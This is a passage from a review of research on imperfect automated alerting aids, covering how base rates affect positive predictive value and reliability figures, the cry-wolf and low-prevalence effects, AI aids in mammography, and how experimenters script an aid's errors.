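(1 − b)/b × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

At a base rate of 1%, if misses and false alarms are equally bad, the detector should signal an event only when the evidence is at least 99 times as probable with an event as without one. For the detector in the table, this threshold is close to the setting in the last row. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the required ratio drops to 1, and the detector has a hit rate of 0.93, a false-alarm rate of 0.07 and a PPV of 0.12.

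A designer who takes the base rate into account may therefore still choose an aid whose alarms are mostly false. However, the rule assumes that each false alarm does a fixed amount of harm. If frequent false alarms lead people to ignore the true ones as well, the lenient setting does more harm than the rule assumes.

Cazares describes another solution, which is to use two detectors in sequence. In her example, the 590 items that the first scanner flags go to a second, more expensive scanner. About 15% of these items contain explosives, compared with 1% of the original cargo. The second scanner flags 88 of the 90 dangerous items and 20 of the 500 harmless ones, so its PPV is 0.81.

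Most of this improvement comes from the higher base rate. If the second scanner had checked all the cargo with the same hit and false-alarm rates, it would have found about 98 bombs and given 400 false alarms, a PPV of only 0.20. In practice its PPV might be higher, since the full cargo would include the easily recognised harmless items that the first scanner probably removes. A drawback of the two-stage arrangement is that the second scanner never checks the ten bombs that the first one missed.

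### The Conflict Probe

The FAA's conflict-prediction tool, the Conflict Probe, shows how much a reliability figure can depend on the count of non-events. It uses aircraft speeds, headings and flight plans to warn air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes before two aircraft come too close. Many controllers thought it gave too many false or unnecessary warnings.

Engineers tested the tool on about 17,000 pairs of aircraft in recorded traffic from the Washington control centre. They defined a conflict as a pair less than 5 nautical miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically at the same time. They tried 30 combinations of settings and improvements. Rein and colleagues took the best result on each measure and compared it with the better of two baseline versions:

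| Measure | Baseline | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability, all correct rejections counted | 0.918 | 0.964 |
| Reliability, no correct rejections counted | 0.104 | 0.192 |
| Hit rate | 0.916 | 0.910 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.082 | 0.035 |
| PPV | 0.105 | 0.198 |

With every correct rejection included, the tool is far above both pooled crossover points, 0.70 and 0.65. Without them, it is far below both.

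The hit rate, false-alarm rate and PPV imply that only about 1% of the pairs were conflicts. A tool that never gave a warning would therefore have a reliability of about 0.99 on the same pairs, higher than the Conflict Probe's 0.964. The improvements raised reliability, counting all correct rejections, by less than five percentage points, but they cut the false alarms for each true alarm from about nine to four, which a controller would surely notice.

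Between the two extremes, almost any reliability is possible. The published rates imply roughly 146 hits, 14 misses, 589 false alarms and 16,250 correct rejections. These counts are approximate because the best results may not have come from the same test run. The next table varies only the number of correct rejections.

| Correct rejections counted | Base rate | False-alarm rate | Reliability | PPV |
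|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16,250 | 0.9% | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| One in ten | 6.7% | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| One in twenty | 10.2% | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| None | 21.4% | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The tool and its warnings are identical in every row. An analyst who counted about one in every 13 correct rejections would get a reliability of 0.70. The PPV stays the same because its formula contains only hits and false alarms.

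### Which non-events should count

Nobody has a sound way to identify the non-events that matter, so counting only those is not a reliable remedy. The engineers chose their limits of 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet because these gave a reasonably sized set. A similar test with Chicago traffic used 30 nautical miles and 5,000 feet. Rein and colleagues argue that the tool should get no credit for staying silent about pairs near these limits, since its silence gives the controller no useful information.

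A narrower boundary would have to separate pairs of aircraft that a controller might worry about from those the controller would dismiss. In the simulation described in *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Willems, Masalonis and colleagues, 2016), several of the eight controllers wanted warnings about pairs that would pass just outside the 5-mile limit, but their preferred distances ranged from 5.5 to 8 miles. The distinction also depends on more than distance, because the same gap might be acceptable on a clear day but not in turbulence, when an aircraft is less likely to keep to its expected path.

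This disagreement also affects the hits and false alarms. If the tool warns about two aircraft at the same altitude that pass 5.1 miles apart, the warning is a false alarm under the strict definition, although many controllers would want to watch the pair. The engineers therefore tried a second scoring method that could treat an encounter as partly a conflict, and the best PPV rose from 0.198 to 0.348. Timing raises a similar problem. The tool eventually announced nearly every conflict, so most of the "misses" in the Washington data were late warnings.

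In other tasks, even the unit of counting is arbitrary. Cazares gives the example of a vehicle that searches a road for buried bombs. Analysts can count its hits, misses and false alarms, but to count correct rejections they have to divide the road into sections. Suppose that a 10-kilometre road contains five bombs and the detector finds four of them, with 16 false alarms in other places. It makes 17 errors, so its reliability depends on the length of a section:

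| Length of a section | Sections | Reliability | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 100 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| 10 m | 1,000 | 0.983 | 0.20 |
| 1 m | 10,000 | 0.998 | 0.20 |

For such systems, Cazares recommends reporting false alarms per unit of distance, area or time, which here would be 1.6 per kilometre. In experiments where participants watch a gauge continuously, dividing the session into trials solves the problem only arbitrarily, because each trial could be longer or shorter.

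### Different measures under one name

Researchers calculate reliability in different ways, which makes it hard to compare their experiments with a common threshold. In the Berlin alarm study, for example, Onnasch and colleagues gave the reliability of their worst alarm as 68.75%. This figure is a hit rate, because the alarm detected 11 of the 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute block and gave no false alarms.

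To calculate the system's reliability as the share of all occasions on which it is right, we have to divide the block into occasions. Each malfunction lasted up to ten seconds, so we could use 60 ten-second periods. If every malfunction falls in a different period, the system is right in 55 of the 60, a reliability of 0.92. With 20 half-minute periods, it would be right in 15 of the 20, a reliability of 0.75. Both figures are above 70% correct, so the benefit the system produced is not evidence against a threshold at that level.

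The experiments that Rein and colleagues pooled differ in the same way. Three of them tested an aid with a listed reliability of 0.75:

| Task | Reliability | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual search | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Combat identification | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Air traffic control | 0.75 | 1.00 | Unknown | 0.75 |

The first two figures include correct rejections but come from different base rates. Targets were present on about 9% of occasions in the search task and about half of them in combat identification. In the search task, an aid that never marked anything would have been about 91% reliable. The actual aid was right less often, but it could still direct attention. Given these rates, it marked about 30% of the possible places, and those places contained 75% of the targets. This may be why it improved performance even though more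 than three quarters of its alarms were false.

The air traffic control figure does not include correct rejections. An aid with a hit rate of 1 and a PPV of 0.75 misses nothing and gives one false alarm for every three hits. Its reliability can be 0.75 only if the calculation excludes the times it was correctly silent.

The same check on the rest of the team's table identifies four studies, with 11 of the 34 comparisons, whose figures are consistent only if correct rejections were left out. Six studies, with 19 comparisons, included them, and the other two gave too little detail to tell. One of the four is the 2006 drone flight study, which supplied six of the nine negative effects in the analysis. Counting many correct rejections would raise its aids' reliability figures, so the harm they did would appear at a higher level of reliability.

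Leaving correct rejections out of the reliability measure has a large effect on the pooled result. The table has enough data to do this for 30 of the 34 comparisons, by dividing hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. Across those 30, the correlation between reliability and the benefit of the aid is only about 0.03 with this measure, compared with about 0.61 with the reliability figures as listed.

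Accuracy may still matter. Leaving out correct rejections lowers the reliability figure for aids in tasks with rare events, where false alarms easily outnumber hits, and in several of those tasks people had nothing else to do and benefited from almost any help. More reliable aids also had better results in all six studies that tested two levels on one task. But when reliability is calculated the same way for every experiment, the relationship between reliability and results across experiments disappears, and the regression cannot locate a crossover point without it.

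### What a threshold in percent correct can mean

A threshold of 70% correct has a definite meaning only if the base rate and the rule for counting non-events are specified. The pooled estimates combine studies with different base rates and counting rules. In the studies that give enough detail, base rates ranged from about 5% to 50%. The artificial detection task was at the low end, and its aid scored 0.95 while announcing only 40% of the events, about the same score as an aid that never gave an alarm would have received.

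Even with an agreed method of counting, a threshold found with common events cannot be applied to rare ones. An aid that is right on 70% of events and 70% of non-events has a reliability of 0.70 at any base rate. Its PPV, however, is 0.70 when events occur half the time, 0.21 when they occur on 10% of occasions and 0.02 when they occur on 1%. At 1%, a person would have to check about 43 alarms to find one real event. If an experiment in which events occurred half the time showed that this aid was just good enough to break even, that would be little reason to expect the same result in a job where nearly all alarms are false.

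A low percentage can also mislead, because it may describe a useful aid. In a later study of the Conflict Probe, Willems and colleagues estimated that settings equivalent to the existing tool had a reliability of 61.8%. They used the formula that includes correct rejections, which had given 0.918 for the better baseline version in the Washington data. The counts must therefore differ, perhaps because the later analysis included fewer distant pairs or treated more warnings as false.

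The researchers had planned to compare five levels of reliability, from 59.9% to 85.7%, and find the lowest that controllers would accept. They couldn't do this because a software fault caused every session to run with settings that should have been less reliable than the existing tool's. Controllers still benefited from having the warnings on the main radar screen. They corrected unsuitable altitude instructions in less than half the time they took when the warnings appeared only on a secondary display, which they were too busy to use.

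The tool's reliability was below both pooled crossover points on the team's own scale. But with the improved algorithms, the main screen showed only the most serious warnings, and most of the false alarms were in a less serious category that stayed on the secondary display. The percentage described the tool's whole output, whereas the controllers worked with a smaller, more accurate part of it.

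## How people respond when most alarms are false

When events are rare, most of an aid's alarms can be false even if the aid is usually right. How much it helps then depends on whether people follow its alarms and silences, ignore them, or check the raw data. Rarity also affects how carefully people search on their own.

### Which number people respond to

Each time, a participant gets either an alarm or silence, so the PPV and NPV may matter more to them than overall reliability. Schuler's 2024 meta-analysis of 22 studies related all three measures to what people did when they used an imperfect aid while doing another task. Schuler called a response "blind" if the person followed the aid without checking the raw data.

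| Behaviour | Measure of the aid | Slope | Articles | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following an alarm blindly | PPV | 0.74 | 12 | 93 |
| Checking after an alarm | PPV | −0.52 | 3 | 21 |
| Trusting silence blindly | NPV | 0.89 | 9 | 82 |
| Checking during silence | NPV | −0.90 | 2 | 20 |
| Following the aid blindly, alarm or silence | Reliability | 0.57 | 12 | 105 |

A slope of 0.74 means that blind compliance rose by about 7 percentage points for every 10-point rise in PPV. The slope for overall reliability is lower, but it comes from a different set of results, so the table cannot show which measure predicts behaviour best. The findings on checking are less certain because they come from only two or three articles.

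Schuler points out that people followed alarms blindly about as often as they checked them when the PPV was near 70%, which is close to Wickens and Dixon's threshold. But their threshold is an overall reliability, not a PPV. Schuler's figure also marks a change in behaviour and does not show where an aid stops being useful.

A better test is to keep the detector the same and change only the base rate, as Manzey and colleagues did in experiments published in 2014 and reviewed by Schuler. Participants played the operator of a chemical plant. The detector's sensitivity and criterion imply a hit rate of about 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of about 0.40. Manzey and colleagues varied the PPV from 0.10 to 0.90 and the NPV from 0.98 to 0.41 by changing how often faults occurred, from roughly 5% to 82% of occasions. The detector's overall reliability would have changed much less, from about 0.61 to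 0.76.

When participants could not check the raw data, most either followed nearly every alarm or ignored nearly every one. Some ignored nearly all alarms when the PPV was 0.50 or lower, but nobody did so at higher values. Participants consistently disregarded the absence of an alarm only at the lowest NPV. In Schuler's own experiment, with 125 people in five conditions, participants also adjusted separately to the PPV and the NPV.

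Group averages can misrepresent how individuals adjust. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang gave 41 students an aid with a PPV of 0.70 and an NPV of 0.84, without telling them how accurate it was. Over 100 trials, average blind compliance rose from 29% to 54% and average blind reliance from 44% to 65%, so the group seemed to be moving towards probability matching.

Few individuals did this. In the last 25 trials, about 15 of the 41 blindly followed more than 90% of alarms, and about as many blindly followed fewer than 10%. A smooth slope such as Schuler's 0.74 may therefore partly reflect how many people switched to always following the alarm, rather than a gradual change in each person.

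### The cry-wolf effect

People who have met many false alarms may ignore a true one or respond to it late. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, a term from a 1984 book by Shlomo Breznitz. Schuler and Yang describe a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton in which most participants responded to some alarms and not others. Just under 10% never responded when 25% of alarms were true and always responded when 75% were.

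Ignoring every alarm with a positive predictive value (PPV) below 0.50 is the best policy if a person cannot check the alarms and a missed event does as much harm as a needless response. The participants in the chemical-plant experiments who ignored nearly all alarms did so only at a PPV of 0.50 or lower. Ignoring alarms is more worrying when a miss is much more harmful than a false alarm, or when people could easily have checked.

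Manzey and colleagues found that participants ignored far fewer alarms when they could check the raw data, even if checking took extra effort. Participants began to ignore alarms again when the concurrent task became more demanding. This fits the experiment with drone pilots, who could see the gauges at any time but still responded slowly to a false-alarm-prone alert when they were busy.

### Air traffic controllers

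Evidence from real work is less clear. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar recordings to examine 497 alerts at five US facilities. These alerts warn a controller that two aircraft are about to come too close. For each alert, the researchers determined whether it was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, how long the response took and whether the aircraft did come too close.

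Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not respond less often or more slowly to true ones, so Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that controllers had learned to ignore alerts. They also found no link between false alerts and aircraft coming too close.

This result conflicts with the laboratory finding that people comply less as the PPV falls. One likely reason is that controllers watch the raw data as their main job. They often acted before the alert came, so many of their responses did not depend on it. The study therefore shows that false alerts did little visible harm to people already monitoring the traffic, but it does not show that those people still trusted the alerts.

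The test is also limited because, with only five facilities to compare, a modest cry-wolf effect could easily go unnoticed. And a PPV of 53% is not especially low for air traffic control. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances in facilities of the same kind. They based these estimates on how often and when controllers responded, so the nuisance counts could include true alerts that controllers wrongly ignored.

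*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports a far more extreme case from West Africa, where experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts that one system gave over 11 months and judged 313 of them false. The 2009 results cannot show how controllers would respond to a system whose alerts are almost never true.

### Whether false alarms weaken trust in silence

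As the gauge experiment suggested, false alarms can reduce reliance as well as compliance, whereas misses seem to reduce only reliance.

Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, tested whether this asymmetry remains when people can check. They showed 72 students a blurry picture of nine digits for one second, along with an aid's judgement about whether it contained a 3. The students could answer at once or pay 2 points to see the picture for another three seconds. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10. Each student used one of three aids:

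| Aid | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| False-alarm-prone | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Miss-prone | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Half the students were told they were screening for cancer with an alarm system. The others did the same task, described neutrally as classifying "tissue A" and "tissue B".

In the cancer version, students with the false-alarm-prone aid often looked again after both kinds of message, even though its NPV was as high as the neutral aid's. In the tissue version, students with this aid seldom looked again after either. The asymmetry therefore persisted despite the option to check when the stakes seemed high, but disappeared when they seemed low. This contrast is only suggestive, because the aid's effect on which messages students checked did not differ significantly between the two versions.

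The asymmetry may arise because false alarms are more noticeable than misses. Alternatively, people may be especially afraid of missing an event, so that any doubt about the aid makes them reluctant to trust it when it reports nothing. Wiczorek and Meyer favour the second explanation because students checked "no target" messages more often than "target" messages overall, and did so even with the neutral aid. The scoring cannot explain this, since a miss and a false alarm lost students the same number of points.

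A 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey, which Schuler also reviews, supports this explanation. Blind compliance fell by about 25% when the PPV dropped from 90% to 70%, and blind reliance fell by the same amount when the NPV dropped only from 98% to 93%. Across all the studies in Schuler's meta-analysis, however, the slopes for blind compliance and blind reliance did not differ significantly (p = 0.37). The difference between the slopes for checking was larger but still inconclusive (p = 0.08).

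### What to tell participants

Experimenters often tell participants how accurate an aid is, but accuracy can be calculated in several ways. In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) compared three ways of describing an aid's accuracy. They analysed data from 60 students who used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target and looked for a person in photographs from simulated drones. Students could see only one task at a time, so checking the photographs interrupted the joystick task.

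A threat appeared on 30% of trials. Each student used a weaker aid for 50 trials and a stronger one for 50, in varying order. One group learned each aid's overall reliability (74% and 90%). A second group learned each aid's PPV (54% and 78%) and NPV (92% and 97%). The third learned each aid's hit rate (87% and 93%) and correct-rejection rate, the share of trials without a threat on which the aid stays silent (69% and 89%).

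| Information given | Silences trusted blindly, weaker aid | Silences trusted blindly, stronger aid | Score per trial, weaker aid | Score per trial, stronger aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 47% | 80% | 10.58 | 12.15 |
| PPV and NPV | 84% | 91% | 10.97 | 12.22 |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 38% | 60% | 9.93 | 11.38 |

Students could score up to 15 points, 10 for the joystick task and 5 for detection. Those who received the hit and correct-rejection rates scored significantly lower than both other groups. They were just as accurate at finding threats, but they checked the photographs more often while the aid was silent and did worse at the joystick task. Students who received predictive values relied on the aid more than those who received its overall reliability, but their total scores were not significantly higher. Compliance and stated trust did not differ significantly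 between the groups.

Du and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of combining a hit rate or correct-rejection rate with the base rate. People often neglect the base rate or confuse a conditional probability with its inverse. Someone who hears that an aid correctly stays silent on 69% of safe trials may think that its silence is right 69% of the time. For the weaker aid, the true figure was 92%, because most trials contained no threat. This mistake would lead people to check too often when the aid was silent, as participants did.

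The same confusion should make people trust alarms too much, since the weaker aid's hit rate was 87% and its PPV only 54%. Students who were told the hit rate blindly followed 33% of its alarms, compared with 18% for those told the PPV, but the difference was not significant. The experiment did not test base-rate neglect directly, because Du and colleagues did not tell the students how common threats were. Even someone who knew Bayes' rule would have had to estimate the base rate from experience.

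The confusion could do more harm in real settings, where rarer events widen the gap between the hit rate and the PPV.

Counts may be easier to understand than percentages. Schuler describes a 1998 study by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer in which 48 physicians worked out the predictive values of medical tests. They were right in 10% of cases when they received probabilities and in 46% when they received numbers of patients. In an experiment with an automated aid, Schuler gave people predictive values, counts or no information. Those who received either predictive values or counts adjusted to the aid only slightly faster than those who received no information, perhaps because feedback after each trial let everyone learn from experience.

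### How rarity affects the human detector

People searching without an aid also miss more targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people looked for a tool among overlapping objects. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*.

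*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is the largest synthesis of experiments that vary how often targets appear. It combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition in which 1–30% of trials had a target and one in which 40–60% did. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one, a shift in criterion of 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their sensitivity did not change reliably.

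People may also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. The true shift is probably smaller than 1.80, because small studies tended to report the largest effects. Caruso and colleagues also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons because many publications lacked the necessary data.

The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Laboratory experiments that give feedback on every trial may therefore overestimate how many rare events people would miss at work, where they seldom learn immediately whether they were right.

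Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers added known cancer cases to the normal work of a 14-radiologist practice, bringing the share of cases with cancer to about 1%. The radiologists missed more of these cancers than colleagues from the same practice did in a laboratory set with many cancers. Other clinical studies have found little effect of prevalence, so the size of the effect in medical work remains uncertain.

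### Rare cancers and an imperfect aid

An experiment has to vary both the prevalence of targets and the aid to show how the two problems combine. *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) varied both, using non-experts who learned to recognise one particular cancer. A simulated aid drew a red box around a suspicious area. Of every 100 images with cancer, it marked the cancer in 60, marked the wrong place in 20 and drew no box in the other 20. It also drew a box on 24% of healthy images.

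Twenty-four people completed 200 trials with a cancer in half the images and 5,000 with a cancer in 2%. The next table gives the share of cancers they missed and the share that another 24 people missed without an aid in a separate experiment. The last row weights the three results for the aid by how often each occurred.

| | Cancer in 50% of images | Cancer in 2% of images |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.7% | 10.2% |
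| Aid marked the cancer | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Aid marked the wrong place | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| Aid silent | 1.7% | 25.8% |
| All cancers with the aid | 0.9% | 11.5% |

When cancers were rare, people with the aid found more of the cancers it marked than people without it did, but they missed a quarter of the cancers it didn't mark, significantly more than the unaided group missed. Overall, these extra misses cancelled the gains. The comparison is rough because the unaided group consisted of different people and did only 1,000 trials at low prevalence.

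Based on the image counts, about 58% of the boxes contained a cancer when cancers were common, but only 5% when they were rare. The share of unmarked images that were cancer-free (the NPV) rose from 79% to 99.5%. It therefore became more reasonable, on average, to trust the aid when it marked nothing, even though doing so led people to miss more cancers.

Kunar and colleagues describe the misses as over-reliance on the aid, but the low-prevalence effect may account for some of them. In the rare-cancer condition, 2% of all images contained a cancer, but only about 0.5% of the images without a box did. People who responded to this lower rate would search those images less carefully.

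The result changed when people had to look for any of eight masses, four cancerous and four benign. Without an aid, they missed 8.5% of cancers when masses were common and 20% when masses were rare. With the aid, the weighted miss rates were about 9% and 10%, so the aid roughly halved misses when masses were rare. But in that condition, people with the aid also reported a mass in about 36% of healthy images, compared with 13% without it. They may have found more cancers largely because they were more willing to report a mass.

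People can also trust an aid's silence even when that silence is usually wrong. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment with 60 mammograms, including 14 in which an AI system missed a cancer and six in which it correctly found nothing. The system's silence was therefore right only 30% of the time. When it missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (hit rate) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also looked at fewer places in these images. Sixty cases may be too few for readers to learn how often the system's silence is wrong, so they may have relied on their expectations of such systems.

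The base rate in an experiment can affect whether an aid seems to help people find more events. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compared radiologists' judgments of the same 758 examinations, half of them with cancer, in routine screening and in a reader study.

| | Cancers flagged | Healthy examinations not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Routine screening, no AI | 64% | 96% |
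| Reader study, no AI | 84% | 67% |
| Reader study, with AI | 78% | 85% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

In the reader study, where cancers were common, radiologists flagged far more examinations than the original radiologists had. The AI system, whose threshold came from a setting where cancer was as rare as usual, led them to flag fewer healthy examinations but also fewer cancers.

In the reader study, the AI system appears harmful if judged only by cancers found. In routine screening, radiologists working alone had flagged only 64% of the same cancers, fewer than the system did, so its advice might have helped them find more. The study cannot show this, because it had no routine-screening condition with AI and different radiologists did the two sets of readings.

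## How experimenters set the level and script the errors

An experimenter who writes a script must choose the aid's reliability, the balance and order of its errors, and the base rate. Published studies usually give a reason for the reliability they use, but the reasons vary, and some studies treat the 0.70 threshold as more precise than the evidence supports.

### Reasons for choosing a level

Many experimenters stay above the threshold so that the aid is worth using. In *Effects of conflict alerting system reliability and task difficulty on pilots' conflict detection*, Xu, Wickens and Rantanen (2007) had 24 pilots judge how closely another aircraft would pass, some with an alert that was right on 83% of trials. About half the pilots depended on it. They made better estimates when it was right and did no worse than unaided pilots when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues conclude that imperfect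 alerts help "at least as long as this reliability remains high (above 80%)". The 80% figure reflects the level tested and is not an estimate of where the benefit ends.

Other researchers deliberately go below the threshold. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, studied how people's trust in a threat detector changes from trial to trial. Earlier studies of this kind had mostly used aids that were right at least 70% of the time, so Chung and Yang tested five levels from 62% to 70%. They cite Wickens and Dixon's synthesis for the claim that "70% reliability is considered a threshold at which automation becomes useful".

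This treats an average as a fixed boundary. Four of the five levels fall within the wider interval reported for the original synthesis (0.63 to 0.77), and all five within the interval from the FAA re-analysis (0.39 to 0.72). The study also had no baseline condition, so it cannot show whether any of the five aids did harm. Other papers cite the same synthesis for different numbers, such as the 70–75% in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*.

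A third approach is to match the error rate of real systems. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) asked 56 people to find one object among 48 in a room while wearing a headset that displayed cues over the real scene. For half of the people, the cue indicated the wrong object on 17% of trials. Warden and colleagues say this rate "may indeed be typical of many automation systems in use" and cite the synthesis as evidence that such an aid still helps. To support the claim that the rate is typical, they cite an article about alarm-related accidents and incidents in aviation, which is weak evidence about a headset that finds objects.

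Session length also limited their choice. Each type of cue had 12 trials, so one wrong cue would have meant an error rate of 8%, two meant 17%, and three would have meant 25%.

Researchers who want to compare a good aid with a poor one choose reliability levels that are far apart. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) used 65% and 90%. Its 193 participants chose uncrewed vehicles for 120 missions with the help of a recommender. The researchers expected people to reject too much good advice from the poor aid and accept too much bad advice from the good one, so they needed a clear contrast.

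Gegoff and colleagues counted the recommender as unreliable whenever it gave inaccurate information, even if it still recommended the better vehicle. Its recommendations could therefore be right more than 65% of the time.

Xu, Ma and colleagues spread the levels further in their vehicle-recognition experiment, using 90%, 70% and 50%. In a task with two equally likely answers, a 50% aid that errs equally often on both gives no information, so experimenters can use it to see how the mere presence of advice affects people. With a wide spread of levels and a baseline condition, they can also look for the crossover point in their own task instead of taking one from other studies.

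*Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* (Monfort, 2017) describes the 70% threshold as "an aggregate estimate from a great variety of studies" that needs further study before anyone applies it to systems that help soldiers identify vehicles.

### From a detector to a list of trials

To build a script from signal detection theory, the experimenter first fixes the number of trials, the base rate, and the detector's sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c). The last two determine the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

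hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ, the inverse of z, converts a position on the standard normal curve back into a proportion. Multiplying the hit rate by the number of events gives the hits, and the remaining events are misses. Multiplying the false-alarm rate by the number of non-events gives the false alarms, and the remaining non-events are correct rejections. The experimenter then rounds all four counts to whole trials.

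Chung and Yang followed this procedure for a task like the one Du and colleagues used, in which people steered a drifting circle and checked drone photographs for a person. Each participant completed 100 trials. Chung and Yang took their detector from Manzey and colleagues' chemical-plant experiments and report a d′ of 1.09 and a c of −0.20.

At the 70% level, 50 of the 100 trials contained a threat. The reported sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) give a hit rate of Φ(0.745) = 0.77 and a false-alarm rate of Φ(−0.345) = 0.365, or about 39 hits, 11 misses, 18 false alarms and 32 correct rejections. The published script has 40 hits, 10 misses, 20 false alarms and 30 correct rejections, which give a hit rate of 0.80, a false-alarm rate of 0.40, a d′ of 1.09 and a c of −0.29. The reported criterion therefore seems to be slightly wrong, although the sensitivity is right.

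The five scripts were as follows. The predictive values are calculated from the counts.

| Reliability | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Base rate | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 8 | 2 | 36 | 54 | 10% | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| 64% | 16 | 4 | 32 | 48 | 20% | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| 66% | 24 | 6 | 28 | 42 | 30% | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| 68% | 32 | 8 | 24 | 36 | 40% | 0.57 | 0.82 |
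| 70% | 40 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50% | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The hit rate is 0.80 and the false-alarm rate is 0.40 in every row, so all five aids are the same detector and only the number of threats changes. With these rates, reliability is 0.60 + 0.20 × base rate, so raising the base rate from 10% to 50% adds eight percentage points to it.

This makes the labels hard to interpret. From the first row to the last, reliability rises by 8 points, the PPV rises by 49, and the NPV falls by 21. If participants had behaved differently at 62% and 70%, the cause could have been the rarity of threats or the share of true alarms. At the 62% level, someone who ignored the aid and never reported a threat would have been right on 90% of trials.

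An experimenter can compare a worse detector with a better one by keeping the base rate constant and changing d′. With 50 threats in 100 trials and a neutral criterion, a d′ of 0.61 gives 31 hits, 19 misses, 19 false alarms and 31 correct rejections, a reliability of 62%. A d′ of 1.05 gives 35 hits, 15 misses, 15 false alarms and 35 correct rejections, a reliability of 70%. In both cases, the PPV and NPV equal the reliability.

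Rounding is easy with 100 trials and convenient rates, but a shorter block may not allow the exact reliability wanted. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, analysed three experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues in which students classified ships with an aid's advice. In the first, the ships came in blocks of eight, and no whole number of errors in eight gives a reliability of 90%. The experimenters made the aid right seven times in each of four blocks and eight times in another, so it was right on 36 of 40 ships, or 90%.

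Rounding changes the hit rate more when events are rare. A block of 40 trials with a base rate of 10% has four events, so an 80% hit rate would require 3.2 hits. Rounding to three lowers the hit rate to 75%. Experimenters should therefore recalculate every measure from the final counts and report those values.

Some software now handles part of this work. *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery*, a set of tasks that people perform at the same time, includes automation that can take over a task and perform it at a reliability level set in a parameter file. But a single reliability setting does not determine the balance of misses and false alarms, so the experimenter has to check that separately.

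### Where the errors fall

Two participants can see the same number of errors and still have very different experiences if the errors occur at different times. Sanchez's 2006 dissertation, *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, describes the distribution of errors in time as "almost completely ignored" in earlier research.

Chung and Yang randomized the trial order separately for each participant. At the 70% level, with 30 errors in 100 trials, about one participant in six would encounter no errors in the first five trials, and about one in six would encounter at least three. Participants with no early errors might begin by trusting the aid, and those with several might begin by doubting it, although its overall reliability is the same for both. Random orders prevent one unusual sequence from affecting a whole group, but they add differences between participants.

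Hutchinson and colleagues instead fixed the number of errors in each short block. In their third experiment, ships came in blocks of ten, and while the aid's reliability was 90%, it made exactly one error in each block. Every participant therefore experienced close to the intended reliability throughout. But this also made errors partly predictable, because a participant who noticed the pattern would know after an error that the aid would be right for the rest of the block.

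The aid's most recent answer also had a large effect on how reliable people in these experiments judged it to be. A questionnaire given just after an error may therefore produce a lower rating than one given ten trials later. Chung and Yang asked for a trust rating after every trial, so their results did not depend on a single moment.

An experimenter must also decide which items the aid gets wrong. Chung and Yang drew photographs at random from a large pool, so their detector was as likely to err on an easy photograph as on a hard one. Warden and colleagues tried to imitate machine vision by having each wrong cue indicate an object that resembled the target in most respects but differed in features such as colour and shape. The target itself was not in the room on those trials.

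That choice made the errors hard to catch. When the cue was an arrow pointing to the object, accuracy was 89% if the arrow was right and 13% if it was wrong. When the cue was a picture of the target, accuracy was 80% if the picture was right and 43% if it was wrong. Cues that were obviously wrong would probably have lowered accuracy less at the same error rate. All of the errors were false alarms, because the cue always indicated something. The experiment therefore could not show how people respond when an aid fails to indicate a target.

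Errors can also differ in size. Xu, Wickens and Rantanen divided their aid's errors equally between misses and false alarms and included both large and small misjudgements of the distance between aircraft. A small error lowers the percentage correct as much as a large one, though a pilot is more likely to notice the large one.

### Instructions and practice

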